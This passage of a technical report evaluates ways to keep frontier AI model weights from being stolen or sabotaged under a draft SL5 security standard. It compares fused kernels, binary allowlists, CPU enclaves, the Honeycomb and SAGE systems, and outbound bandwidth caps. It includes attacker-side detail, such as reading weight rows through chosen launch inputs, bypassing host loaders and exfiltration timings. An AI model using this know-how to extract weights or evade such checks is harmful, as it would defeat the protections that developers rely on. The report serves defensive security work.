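The vendor would need to give the accelerator control over its own memory mappings that the host can't reverse. Customers would need a way to verify the chip remotely and agree on keys with it without going through a trusted program on the host. The firmware would have to hold the list of approved tasks and check tasks against it fast enough to keep the chip busy. NVIDIA already has some of these parts, including attestation and a firewall around GPU memory, but its GPUs share session keys with the driver in the confidential VM. Moving that end of the connection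 to a machine outside the server would require a substantial redesign.

The clearest follow-up is *GUARDAIN* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues), which is by the same four people and seems to be a revised version of the same system, prepared for formal publication. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Orenbach and colleagues, 2026) studies control-flow attestation, in which a device reports the path that a program took through its code. According to the paper, no existing approach attests the CPU and GPU parts of a workload together. It targets safety-critical embedded systems, where an engineer may want evidence that a program ran as intended. Such a report could support SL5's requirement for continuous attestation, but a separate mechanism would have to stop a bad sequence of operations before it finished.

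### Fused kernels

The other remedy in the SL5 Standard is to fuse operations, so that the host has fewer separate operations to rearrange. A fused kernel combines several operations in one operator binary. If a developer fuses Unpack, Multiply and Export, the host can launch all three or none. The unpacked weights can stay in the chip's registers and local memory, so there is no work buffer for another operation to read. Programmers already fuse operations for speed, because it avoids writing intermediate results to the accelerator's main memory and reading them back.

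The host still supplies the fused kernel's input, sizes and output address, and it can launch the kernel any number of times. Anyone who set *x* to (1, 0, …, 0) could therefore still read the first row of *W* from the output of the fused version of the example.

The fused kernel must include enough of the model for its output to be safe to release. If a developer fuses each layer separately and keeps the results between layers in protected memory, the host could still skip layers. It might run only the first layer and the last one, which exports the answer. That answer would come from a much simpler model than the real one, whose weights an attacker could work out more easily. So a developer who fuses only part of a model still needs something that checks the sequence of operations.

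A large model may not fit in one binary. Developers spread such models over many accelerators, which exchange results partway through each layer. A program on one accelerator can't contain the whole exchange with the others, so the host may still be able to interfere between steps.

Thiergart's claim that fused kernels avoid the need to involve the accelerator's vendor is true of writing the kernels, but seems doubtful for the protection as a whole. A GPU that accepts any binary will also accept the old, separate versions of Unpack, Multiply and Export, or more harmful code, if a compromised host sends them. Something has to refuse everything except the verified kernels. On current NVIDIA hardware, only software in the confidential VM can do this, which puts the CPU back in the trusted base. For the accelerator to refuse unverified code itself, as SL5 requires, the vendor has to build the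 check.

### What a proof would have to show

Thiergart requires fused kernels "verified to not exfiltrate data individually or through composition". The standard doesn't define this, but computer security has a suitable concept, noninterference, which means that secrets don't affect what an outsider can observe. An AI service can't fully satisfy it because its answers depend on the weights, so the definition has to make an exception for the answers.

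Let *f(W, x)* be the answer that the service is allowed to return for the input *x* when its weights are *W*. A kernel leaks nothing beyond the answer if the host observes the same thing with any two sets of weights *W* and *W′* for which *f(W, x) = f(W′, x)*. If the host can observe running time, the proof has to cover timing too.

This definition covers only one launch. A verifier could in principle examine every sequence of launches, but the number grows too fast. With 67 binaries, there are 67³, or 300,763, sequences of three launches. Induction is more practical. The verifier picks a property of the whole memory, such as "the part that the host can read contains only approved answers", and proves for each binary that if the property holds before a launch, it also holds afterwards. It then holds after any number of launches in any order. Export would fail this test because it can copy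 weights from protected memory into host memory.

Such a proof assumes that the binary does what its source code describes. GPU programs are mostly written in C and C++, which let a program read or write beyond the end of a buffer by mistake. An attacker who finds such a mistake in an approved kernel can exploit it by passing the kernel unusual arguments. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues) detects these errors on ordinary NVIDIA GPUs, using tags in the pointers and size information stored with each buffer. Earlier tools needed special hardware or software, or made programs too slow to be practical. A tool like this detects only errors that occur while it is running, so it can't show that no input will ever trigger one.

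### Honeycomb proves where a program writes

Static validation, by contrast, analyses a program without running it and draws conclusions about every possible run. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to operator binaries for an AMD GPU, to prove that a binary can access only the memory it should. This is part of the proof needed for a fused kernel, and *Honeycomb* shows how much of that proof is possible today.

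Honeycomb assumes an attacker who controls the operating system, the hypervisor, the GPU drivers and the compiler, and can record traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The customer's program runs in a confidential VM protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. A small monitor at the VM's highest privilege level sits between the program and the GPU. A second monitor, beneath the GPU driver, ensures that the driver starts the GPU correctly and never gives two customers the same page of private memory.

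When the program loads an operator binary, a validator breaks the machine code down into instructions and reconstructs how data flows between them. For every instruction that accesses memory, it derives a formula for the address. Mai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that fills a list with copies of one number. It runs in 128 groups of 256 threads, and each thread writes four bytes. Thread *l* of group *g* writes to

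*address = base + 4 × (256g + l)*

where *base* is the start of the list. The largest possible value of *g* is 127 and that of *l* is 255, so the last write ends exactly 131,072 bytes after *base*. If the list starts slightly further than that from the end of the customer's private memory, no thread can write past the end.

The program doesn't supply *base* until launch, so the validator records a precondition that *base* must be at least 131,076 bytes below the top of the private region. The monitor checks the arguments against the preconditions at every launch and doesn't start the binary if any precondition fails. It also keeps the validated code where other binaries can't change it. Application binaries can't write to the host's memory. Data leaves the GPU only through one trusted program, which encrypts it.

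Honeycomb's validator examines the machine code itself, so Honeycomb doesn't have to trust the compiler or check who signed its output. This could help with run-time compilation, and PyTorch generated some of the binaries Mai and colleagues validated. Validating everything for their largest test, a training program called NanoGPT, took 162 milliseconds, and no single binary in any test took more than about 30 milliseconds.

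The table shows the work involved for four of the 23 applications tested, which are the three neural networks and Canny, an edge detector for images. A run-time check is code that a developer must add where the validator can't prove that an access is safe.

| Program | Operator binaries | Memory instructions | Preconditions | Run-time checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (classifies images) | 24 | 1,531 | 443 | 0 |
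| BERT (processes text) | 14 | 1,768 | 181 | 0 |
| NanoGPT (trains a language model) | 67 | 7,202 | 1,529 | 44 |
| Canny (detects edges) | 4 | 55 | 18 | 0 |

Matrix multiplications were easy to validate because their memory accesses follow a regular pattern. Each one needs about 30 preconditions, which Mai and colleagues generated with a script. Indirect accesses, where a program looks up an address in memory and then uses it, were harder. NanoGPT does this when it sorts data during training, which is why it needs run-time checks. Sorting took less than 0.02% of the running time, so the checks had no practical effect on speed.

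BERT ran 2% slower with Honeycomb, and NanoGPT showed no measurable slowdown. Across all the applications, results ranged from 27% slower to 11% faster, with the speedup due to a simpler driver. The monitor adds about 8 microseconds to each launch. That would add 1.4% to the 580-microsecond matrix multiplication in Hugging Face's tutorial, although the tutorial used a different GPU. Programs made up of many tiny operations slow down more. So do programs that constantly move data between CPU and GPU, because encryption lowered the maximum transfer speed from 10.63 to 2.20 gigabytes per second. One test that made 108,000 transfers of 400 bytes each ran 42% slower for this reason.

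### What Honeycomb leaves unproved

Honeycomb checks where a binary can write, but not what the written data reveals. A binary that copies weights into an output buffer inside private memory would pass validation, because both locations belong to the same customer. Encrypting the data on its way out would protect the weights from the host, as on the H100, but not from malicious software inside the confidential VM. Honeycomb also does not compare launches with an approved sequence.

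The system also depends on the CPU's TEE and checks preconditions on the CPU, so it wouldn't meet SL5's requirement that the accelerator do the checking. In the prototype, Mai and colleagues had not yet enabled SEV-SNP for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver, because they had difficulty passing the GPU through to it. Their threat model excludes side channels.

The tests used a consumer GPU, an RX 6900 XT with 16 gigabytes of memory, and two language models with 110 and 124 million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and run on many accelerators at once. The validator rejects code that modifies itself or jumps to an address computed at run time, and developers sometimes have to rewrite a program because the compiler has optimised it in a way the validator can't analyse. Mai and colleagues found it harder to make PyTorch use the validated binaries than to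 validate them, and eventually modified the software underneath PyTorch. A version for NVIDIA GPUs would have to decode their machine code, which NVIDIA documents much less fully than PTX.

### Programs that change often

Thiergart notes only that fused kernels "may increase implementation complexity", and gives no estimate. The standard leaves open whether either remedy is feasible, and the answer probably differs greatly between inference, training, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

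Inference with a finished model is the easiest case because the operations stay the same for weeks and the output is short. It is also the only case with measurements from the Ascend-CC prototype.

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, so the sequence is stable once a run has started. But training involves more kinds of operation than inference, as the difference between BERT and NanoGPT in the table suggests. It also has to save the weights regularly in case of a failure, so the approved sequence must include an operation that exports the whole model. Keeping the weights secret then depends on the accelerator encrypting them with a key that the host doesn't have. If engineers change the program during a run to fix a problem, they need a new approved sequence or a new fused kernel before they can continue. With thousands of accelerators waiting, even an hour's delay is expensive.

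Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data. A company that fine-tunes many models by the same method could reuse one approved program with different data each time, but a researcher developing a new method couldn't.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is the hardest case because a fused kernel hides the intermediate results that researchers want to see. An approved operation for reading any intermediate result would be very close to Export in the example above, because with the right inputs, a series of intermediate results from one layer reveals that layer's weights. A developer could fuse the analysis with the model so that the kernel releases only a summary, but someone would have to verify a new kernel for each new question. Ascend-CC's ban on debugging commands points to the same conflict between inspecting a model and protecting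 its weights.

Static validation suits these changing programs better than either SL5 remedy because it takes milliseconds and doesn't require anyone to approve each version, but it proves the least. It might work to combine the approaches, so that a validator confines every new binary to protected memory and only a few fixed, carefully verified operations can release data from it. Researchers could then change most of their code freely. The verified operations would still have to limit what they release, and no system described here has tried this with a large model.

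### Two other designs for trusted checkers

Feng and colleagues designed sNPU for neural processing units built into the same chip as the CPU, as in phones. One component uses the regular patterns in which neural networks read data to check the NPU's memory accesses a tile at a time. Another isolates tasks from each other inside the NPU, including in the local memory that LeftoverLocals exploited and in the connections between cores. A small trusted program on the CPU makes the remaining security checks, so the driver, the compiler and the AI framework don't need to be trusted.

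In a prototype on reprogrammable hardware, sNPU's checks added less than 1% to the hardware and no measurable running time, whereas existing methods add up to 20% to running time. This suggests that hardware can check every memory access with little overhead if designers plan for it from the start. Feng and colleagues believe that their techniques would also work on separate accelerators. But sNPU relies on a secure CPU core and the monitor that runs on it, so the CPU remains in the trusted base. Its threat model also excludes physical attacks and side channels.

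*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate checker next to the accelerator. The system, FlexHEG, is meant to let AI developers prove claims about how they use their chips, for example to a regulator or under an international treaty, without revealing their models. An auditable "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator's work and applies rules that can change only if designated parties approve. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering, and in the strictest version it permanently disables the accelerator if someone tries to open it.

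In the version of FlexHEG that Petrie and Aarne favour for strong guarantees, the guarantee processor sits in the path of the accelerator's data, so its guarantees don't depend on trusting what happens inside the accelerator. They also discuss having developers declare a workload's graph of computations in advance. A processor that could compare this graph with the actual work might also detect composition attacks, though they discuss the declaration for a different purpose. FlexHEG is still a proposal, and they list accurate recording of the computation as future research.

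Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such hardware into all the leading accelerators. Replacing the older chips in frontier AI development would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Only the first figure applies to a company setting up its own Weight Enclave, because it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the industry to replace its chips. If a manufacturer started in late 2026, suitable accelerators would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030, while the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Petrie and Aarne suggest that third parties could act sooner by replacing the network card attached to each accelerator with one that contains the guarantee processor.

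## What can be checked or limited outside the accelerator?

An AI company whose accelerators can't refuse unsigned operator binaries can either check the code before it reaches the accelerator or limit the harm that malicious code could do there. Most of the checks depend on the host in some way, so they differ mainly in how much protection remains after an attacker takes over the host.

### Signing operator binaries before deployment

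A company can decide in advance which binaries may run. A signed build process for this could have five steps:

1. On a build machine outside the production network, the developer compiles the model for each type of accelerator and each matrix shape that the service will need.
2. The developer tests the binaries on the same type of accelerator, without the real weights.
3. A signing service hashes each tested binary and adds the hash to an allowlist.
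4. The service signs the list, including a version number that can only go up.
5. The production machines receive the binaries and the list, but no compiler.

A loader, the program that passes binaries to the accelerator, then accepts a binary *b* only if its hash *H(b)* is on the current list. The company can withdraw a flawed binary by publishing a new list without it. If the company signed each binary separately, the old signature would stay valid. The version number prevents an attacker from bringing back an old list.

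As well as removing PyTorch's compiler from the production machines, the company has to leave out PTX and make the loader reject it, because NVIDIA's driver can still compile PTX. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023) note in *SAGE* that users have no control over how NVIDIA's tools translate PTX into machine code, so a company would struggle to predict the resulting hash. Leaving out PTX reduces portability more than speed. Libraries such as cuBLAS already contain machine code for particular chips, because ordinary compiled code is often about ten times slower than hand-optimised machine code.

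The build machine becomes an attractive target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives an example from a 2016 security talk, in which build tools for Intel's enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. An attacker on the network could have added malware to them. (Pattern Labs, an AI security company, is now called Irregular.)

One defence is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same source separately and compare the results. A difference means that one of the build machines is compromised or misconfigured. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend this for programs that run in enclaves. It should also work for operator binaries, but because PyTorch's compiler selects binaries by timing, the developer would have to record the chosen candidate once and have both builders compile it.

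SLSA, a set of supply-chain guidelines agreed on by the software industry, lets a company improve its build process one level at a time. The latest version adds levels for source code. Of these, Level 2 focuses on recording the code's history and origin, and Level 3 focuses on continuously enforcing technical controls.

A signed build stops a malicious package or an untested change from entering production unnoticed. On its own, it does not protect against a compromised host, because an attacker who controls the host can ignore the list and send the accelerator any binary.

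### Shapes, updates and run-time compilation

The hardest part of an allowlist is predicting which binaries a service will need. Suppose a language model processes up to 64 requests at once, each up to 8,192 tokens long. That allows 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 combinations of batch size and length, far too many to compile and test separately.

The developer can round the batch size and the length up to the next power of two and fill the gap with padding. With a minimum length of 128 tokens, there are seven batch sizes and seven lengths, so 49 combinations. If 30 operations each needed a separate binary for every combination, the list would have 1,470 entries per type of accelerator. Padding wastes work, since the model would process a request of 1,025 tokens as if it had 2,048. Some binaries can handle a range of shapes, which shortens the list, but they may be slower.

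Updates also add work, because a new version of the compiler or of cuBLAS can change the hash of every binary it produces, even if the mathematics stays the same. The company then has to test and sign all 1,470 again, and a new generation of chips needs its own set. The company is therefore tempted to postpone updates, including security fixes.

A company that can't predict which shapes it will need could run a separate compilation service. The production host would send only the name of an approved model program and the shape it needs. The service would check that the shape is within an agreed range, compile the program, and sign the result. A compromised host could request odd shapes but could not get its own program signed. The first request for each shape would have to wait for the program to compile.

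This is safer than a service that signs whatever binary it receives, but it may not satisfy SL5, which requires testing before deployment in a Weight Enclave. The service could run automatic tests before it signs. Static validation like Mai and colleagues' would be fast enough, though it checks only which memory a binary can access.

### Checking on the host

An allowlist is easiest to enforce on the host, where secure boot can protect the GPU driver and a loader can check the operator binaries.

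GPU drivers usually don't come with the operating system, so a machine with secure boot will refuse them unless somebody signs them with a key it trusts. Strzelczyk and Eidelman (2025), in *How to enable Secure Boot for your AI workloads*, give Google Cloud's procedure:

1. The customer generates a certificate for signing the driver.
2. They create a new virtual machine with secure boot off.
3. They install the GPU driver there and sign it.
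4. They make a disk image of the machine and add their certificate to the image's list of trusted certificates.
5. They start new virtual machines from this image with secure boot on.

A script can do all this in up to 30 minutes. Google leaves secure boot off by default, so a customer who prepares the image but forgets to turn it on gets no protection. If the private key stays in the disk image, an intruder with administrator rights on any machine made from that image can sign a malicious driver.

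Red Hat avoids this problem for its own Linux drivers. According to Red Hat's *Configuring RHEL on Google Cloud with Secure Boot*, its build system signs the drivers in each build with a temporary key, then stops using that key. Customers sign other drivers with keys from separate trusted lists. The Linux kernel also enters a "lockdown" mode, which limits changes to the running kernel, even by an administrator.

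Similar checks exist for other accelerators and set-ups. Intel documents a secure boot procedure that blocks unsigned drivers for its Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 accelerators on Ubuntu Linux. For GPUs shared between virtual machines, NVIDIA's *System Capabilities Supported by vGPU* warns that a machine may not recognise the GPU if the driver lacks a proper signature.

Secure boot covers the driver but not the operator binaries, which ordinary programs send to the GPU after boot. The company therefore has to add a loader that hashes each binary and looks up the hash in the allowlist. If the loader is a library inside each program, a malicious program can bypass it and call the driver directly. It would be safer to let only the loader open the GPU and make every other program go through it. The loader would also have to control copies into GPU memory, to keep out code disguised as data.

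This set-up stops an altered file on disk, a researcher who tries to run an untested binary, and an intruder with an ordinary user account. It does not stop an attacker who takes over the kernel after secure boot finishes.

### Moving the loader into an enclave

The same loader is much harder to attack inside a trusted execution environment on the CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside this enclave, including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They describe how an enclave can get the key to those weights:

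1. The CPU's security hardware measures the enclave's program as it starts.
2. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and obtains a signed attestation report that contains the measurement and the public key.
3. It sends the report to a key management service outside the host.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.

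If an attacker replaces the enclave's program, the service withholds the key. This checks the loader itself, which an ordinary host can't do.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't discuss allowlists for operator binaries, but their design could include one. If the developer puts the list inside the enclave's program, the measurement covers the list, and nobody can change it without changing the conditions for releasing the key. This is very secure, but the company has to approve a new measurement whenever it adds a binary. Alternatively, the enclave could contain only a public key and accept any newer list with a matching signature. Updates would be easier, but anyone who stole the signing key could approve malicious binaries.

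Another way to handle run-time compilation is to run the compiler inside an enclave and have it accept only signed model programs. An attacker on the host could not then change the compiler, its input, or the binary it produces. Nobody would have tested that exact binary, so this would not strictly meet SL5, but it would keep the flexibility that a fixed list removes.

### Native support and bridging

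The CPU's enclave still has to send code and data to a separate chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish between accelerators that natively support confidential computing and those that the designer must "bridge" to the enclave.

An accelerator with native support can isolate its memory, decrypt incoming data and produce its own attestation report. In the strictest version, only the accelerator has the key to the weights, so the host passes along data it can't read and the CPU doesn't need an enclave. But a loader on the CPU couldn't check encrypted binaries, so the accelerator would have to check them.

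In the other version, the CPU's enclave decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, as in NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode. This suits a loader because every binary is unencrypted while in the enclave, where the loader can compare it with the list.

Bridging is for accelerators without these functions. The CPU or the hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) lets only the enclave use the connection to the accelerator. A simpler way is to treat a whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the enclave, but this adds an entire operating system to the software that must be free of exploitable flaws.

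Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging is "not airtight", because data crosses from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. An attacker with a device on that connection could read the weights, and perhaps replace an approved binary after the loader had checked it. The accelerator must also isolate its own memory and disable its debugging functions, or an attacker could access the data there.

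### How an enclave can fail

An enclave protects its loader from the host, but not from bugs in the enclave's own software. That software has to process files and messages that the attacker can manipulate, and a bug in it could let the attacker run programs inside the enclave. Libraries such as PyTorch add to the risk. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the components the program needs.

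If the company fixes a flaw in an enclave but the key management service still releases the weights' key to the earlier version, an attacker can start that version and exploit the flaw to get the key. An attacker can also get the key if the service releases it to an enclave in debugging mode, because the attacker can inspect that enclave's memory.

The key service may be an easier target than the enclave. An attacker who takes over the company's cloud administrator account could change the rules for releasing keys and decrypt the weights without compromising the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when a machine needs to load a model. They also read RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights as requiring, at SL4 and SL5, that keys never leave the enclave. A standard cloud key service would not meet that requirement.

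Most of the evidence for this approach is theoretical. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes its own system for confidential AI services, criticises the Anthropic paper as a high-level overview without an implementation that others can deploy. The Anthropic paper also leaves out training, interpretability research and the connections between accelerators, so it doesn't establish that an enclave could protect all the work done in a Weight Enclave.

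### Timing the GPU to check its code

SAGE, built by Ivanov and colleagues, runs a check on the GPU itself and needs no special hardware there. It uses software-based attestation, in which a program computes a checksum over its own code while a trusted verifier times it. Because the program already uses the whole chip as efficiently as possible, an attacker who adds even a few instructions to fake the result should delay the answer.

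The verifier runs on the host's CPU in an enclave protected by Intel's SGX, which isolates a single program. The check has five steps:

1. The verifier has a checking function copied into the GPU's memory and sends it a random challenge.
2. The function computes a checksum over its own code, reading it in an order that depends on the challenge. An attacker therefore can't prepare the answer beforehand.
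3. The verifier compares the checksum with its own calculation and checks how long the GPU took.
4. If both are right, the verifier and the GPU agree on a secret key.
5. The function on the GPU checks the hash of the user's operator binary and starts it. From then on, the GPU's side of the system accepts only commands authenticated with the key.

Steps 4 and 5 are closer to what SL5 requires than a loader on the host is, because the code that checks the binary runs on the accelerator.

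### What the SAGE experiments found

Ivanov and colleagues tested SAGE on NVIDIA's A100. Over 100 runs, their reference version took an average of 0.4941 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit for an honest answer at

*0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds*

and expected about 0.5% of honest runs to exceed it, in which case the verifier tries again. To simulate an attack, they added one instruction that does nothing to a loop of 428 instructions. The shortest time rose to 0.4966 seconds, just above the limit. It is impressive that a single instruction is detectable, but the margin is only 0.2 milliseconds.

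The reference version has a serious gap, because an attacker could run an altered checking function that computes the checksum from an untouched copy elsewhere in memory. SAGE counters this with self-modifying code, which rewrites one of its own instructions on every pass so that the checksum depends on the code that is actually running. The A100 has no command to reload a changed instruction. The only way to force a reload is to make the loop too large for the instruction cache, the small memory where the GPU keeps upcoming instructions, and this slows the chip down.

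| Version tested | Self-modifying code | Time on the GPU | Share of peak performance | Time for the CPU to compute the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | No | 0.49 s | 99% | 21.6 s (AMD) or 102 s (Intel) |
| Large loop | Yes | 0.13 s | 75% | 10.0 s or 47 s |
| Large loop with a second loop inside | Yes | 12.4 s | 100% | 497 s or 2,337 s |

With the large loop, the GPU is idle a quarter of the time, and an attacker could use that time to hide extra work. The second loop fills the idle time, but the verifier then needs 8 to 39 minutes to compute the correct answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They describe SAGE as practical today, but no version they tested combined self-modifying code, full use of the chip and an acceptable verification time. They think NVIDIA could solve the problem with a small change, such as adding an instruction that clears the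 instruction cache.

Small changes can also escape the checksum by chance. For 2,500,000 random reads of 524,288 memory locations, Ivanov and colleagues calculate the chance of missing a particular location as

*(1 − 1/524,288)^2,500,000 ≈ 0.0085*

This amounts to missing a change in one location about once in 118 checks, though they call it negligible. A second check with a new challenge would reduce the miss rate to about once in 14,000.

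SAGE added less than 5% to the running time of operator binaries that took longer than 14.24 milliseconds. Five percent of 14.24 milliseconds is about 0.7 milliseconds. If the delay is similar for shorter binaries, a 0.58-millisecond matrix multiplication would take more than twice as long. These measurements exclude the time needed to encrypt data.

### What SAGE assumes

SAGE assumes that the GPU's hardware and firmware, the CPU and SGX are trustworthy. The verifier needs the GPU's exact model and clock speed to calculate how long an uncompromised GPU should take to answer. It must also run on the same machine as the GPU, so that if an attacker forwards the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere, the network delay should reveal this. If the machine has several GPUs, the verifier checks the most powerful first, so that an attacker can't use it to answer for a weaker one.

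SAGE protects the user's program only while it runs, and the verifier has to repeat the check before the next program starts. The program must also keep the whole GPU busy, or an attacker could run something alongside it. Ivanov and colleagues had not yet extended SAGE to software such as TensorFlow, which divides its work between CPU and GPU, so running a current language model would take considerable further development.

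Memory is the weakest point. To protect secrets on the GPU, SAGE allocates memory that CUDA can't reach. But an administrator on the host can normally read GPU memory over the PCIe connection without using CUDA. The threat model includes this direct access, and Ivanov and colleagues don't explain how the allocation method would prevent it.

### Isolation, logs and two-person approval

All these checks can fail, so SL5 also limits what an attacker can do with a compromised host. Each Weight Enclave must be within a single facility, such as a building complex, and Thiergart forbids direct network links between enclaves. An intruder in one enclave therefore can't easily move to another, but this isolation doesn't protect the weights already on the compromised host.

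Logs help investigators find out what happened. A loader can keep a tamper-evident log of the hash of every binary it passes to the GPU, but a compromised host can write false entries from the start, or none at all. Records from other machines are more reliable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key management service to decrypt weights, which would show a request at an unusual time even if the host did not record it.

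Two-person approval guards mainly against insiders. For operations on weights, SL5 requires at least one approver to hold the highest of five internal clearance levels. The company can enforce two-person approval with cryptography by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

The same rule could apply to new entries on the allowlist. Two people can't judge a file of machine code by looking at it, so they should approve the source code and rely on a reproducible build to confirm that the binary was built from it. Because approval happens before the binary runs, it can't stop a compromised host from misusing the binary afterwards.

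### A cap on outbound bandwidth

SL5's most distinctive safeguard is hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. Thiergart requires this limit to apply whether or not anyone has noticed an attack, and it is designed for the case where every other defence has failed. A large model's weights are far larger than most of the results researchers need, so a slow connection can be adequate for their work and still hinder a thief.

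The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For an illustrative 1 terabyte of weights (10¹² bytes) and a limit of 1 megabyte per second, that is

*10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days*

At 100 kilobytes per second it takes ten times as long, about 116 days. The table also shows the time needed to steal a less precise copy, for example if the thief rounds each weight from 16 bits to four before sending it.

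| Limit | Full copy (1 TB) | Rough copy (250 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 28 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 2.9 days |
| 100 kB/s | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | 289 days |

These figures assume that the attacker gets the entire connection. The theft would take longer if the attacker shared the connection with legitimate traffic or used only a tenth of its capacity to avoid notice. But if five enclaves hold the same model and each has its own limit, an attacker in all five could take a different part from each and finish five times as fast.

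SL5 does not specify the limit, which is to be set according to the size of the model and the company's threat model. The attacker in SL5's threat model can work for years, so even 116 days may not be long enough unless somebody detects the theft in that time. Thiergart therefore also calls for monitoring traffic patterns and checking normal data for hidden messages.

A low limit is workable for text, since 100 kilobytes per second carries about 25,000 tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token. Thiergart suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave. Training across several sites is much harder under such a limit, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Under SL5, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which become another possible route for theft and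 need their own safeguards.

The cap is the only measure outside the accelerator that holds even if an attacker controls the host and every accelerator in the enclave. This requires that none of those machines can change the settings of the device that enforces the cap.

### What a cap lets through

A cap delays theft in proportion to the size of the data, so it barely protects small secrets. At 100 kilobytes per second, a 256-bit (32-byte) encryption key would leave in a third of a millisecond, and a 50-kilobyte file of training code in half a second. According to RAND, algorithmic insights, the research ideas that make training more efficient, can leak through channels as narrow as a conversation or a visible screen and may save a competitor years of work.

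The cap wouldn't prevent sabotage, which doesn't require any data to leave. A malicious operator binary could introduce small errors into a training run or change a model's answers. SL5 is meant to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, so a company that relies on the cap still needs a way to control which code runs.

### Ranking the substitutes

The ranking below compares each substitute with an accelerator that refuses unsigned binaries even when an attacker controls the host. It omits logs, approvals and the bandwidth cap because they don't check code on its way to the accelerator.

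| Rank | Substitute | Which attacker does it stop? | What remains open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loader in a CPU enclave, with native support in the accelerator | One who controls the host outside the enclave | Flaws in the CPU's isolation or in the enclave's software |
| 2 | Loader in a CPU enclave, bridged to the accelerator | One who controls the host's software, if the hardware keeps other programs away from the accelerator | The same flaws, plus devices on the unencrypted connection |
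| 3 | SAGE | In principle, one who controls the host's software | Copied code or idle capacity, depending on the version; direct access to GPU memory |
| 4 | Loader on an ordinary host with secure boot | An intruder without control of the kernel | Everything, once the attacker controls the kernel |
| 5 | Signed build alone | Someone who tampers with code before release | Everything that happens on the production machine |

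SAGE ranks third because the A100 experiments never combined all its defences. On design alone it would rank first, because its check runs on the GPU. Its lead over the host loader, in fourth place, is also less certain than it appears in the table, since a company can install a host loader now but would have to turn SAGE from a research prototype into a product.

The signed build ranks last on its own, but every other option includes it because a loader needs a trustworthy list. A company with H100s could combine the signed build with the first option. A company with A100s, which have no confidential-computing mode, would have to use bridging and physically protect the connection between the CPU and the GPU.

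## When does a standard accept something else in place of a missing hardware function?

A company whose GPUs can't verify operator binaries might check them in a CPU enclave instead. It is unclear whether this complies with the SL5 Standard, because Thiergart's March 2026 draft gives neither an exception to SI-7(15) nor a list of acceptable substitutes. Older security regimes have four types of rules for equipment that can't meet a requirement: they exempt the equipment, accept equivalent protection, allow limited time to fix the problem, or refuse any exception. None of these regimes was written for accelerators, so applying their rules to a GPU takes some interpretation.

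### The gap in SL5

SL5 does accept substitutes elsewhere. A company can give a new employee provisional access before vetting is complete if it adds compensating controls, which are safeguards that replace a required one and should protect equally well. A company that can't find several suppliers for a critical component may use other supply chain measures. Shielded racks must meet a US National Security Agency specification "or equivalent". If a model is too small for the cap on outbound bandwidth to protect it, Thiergart requires "alternative controls".

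SI-7(15) has no such clause for the signature check. It is more flexible about composition attacks, for which it sets a goal and suggests two methods. The missing clause may be deliberate or an oversight in a first draft.

CNSSI 1253, the US rules for national security systems, exempts components that can't verify their boot process. The draft uses the same phrase, "that support it", to describe its rule on government-validated cryptography. Thiergart relies on CNSSI 1253 only for equipment that SL5 does not cover, so the exemption from boot verification doesn't apply to accelerators.

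In the June web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the March wording on accelerators, and the Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists accelerator availability as unresolved.

### A requirement to ask the vendor

SL5 relies on purchase contracts rather than substitutes. Under SA-4, a contract for accelerators must specify six hardware features: a root of trust, memory isolation that the chip controls, encrypted links between chips, execution integrity verification, attestation and tamper protection. The buyer has to raise these requirements while the vendor is still designing the chip, and the contract must allow for tests before acceptance. Thiergart warns that a company can't gain influence over a vendor's plans retroactively.

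This is sensible for a chip that will go on sale in 2029, but it doesn't help a company that already owns 10,000 H100s, and it does little for one that buys a few hundred GPUs through a reseller. SA-4 also doesn't cover the case where the vendor refuses. NIST's text for the control requires the contract to contain the security requirements and the acceptance criteria, so a company can't comply by asking for them and then signing the vendor's standard terms.

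NIST's own SI-7(15) and the older FedRAMP High version that Cloudaware reproduces also contain no exception. In both cases, the exceptions are in the procedures for applying the catalogue, and SL5 has no comparable procedures yet.

### Exempt if incapable

The most lenient rules apply only to equipment that has the required function. CNSSI 1253, as Thiergart describes it, is one example. Another is CIP-010-4, a mandatory security standard for the power grid from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It took effect in October 2022 and applies to control systems whose failure could seriously affect the grid.

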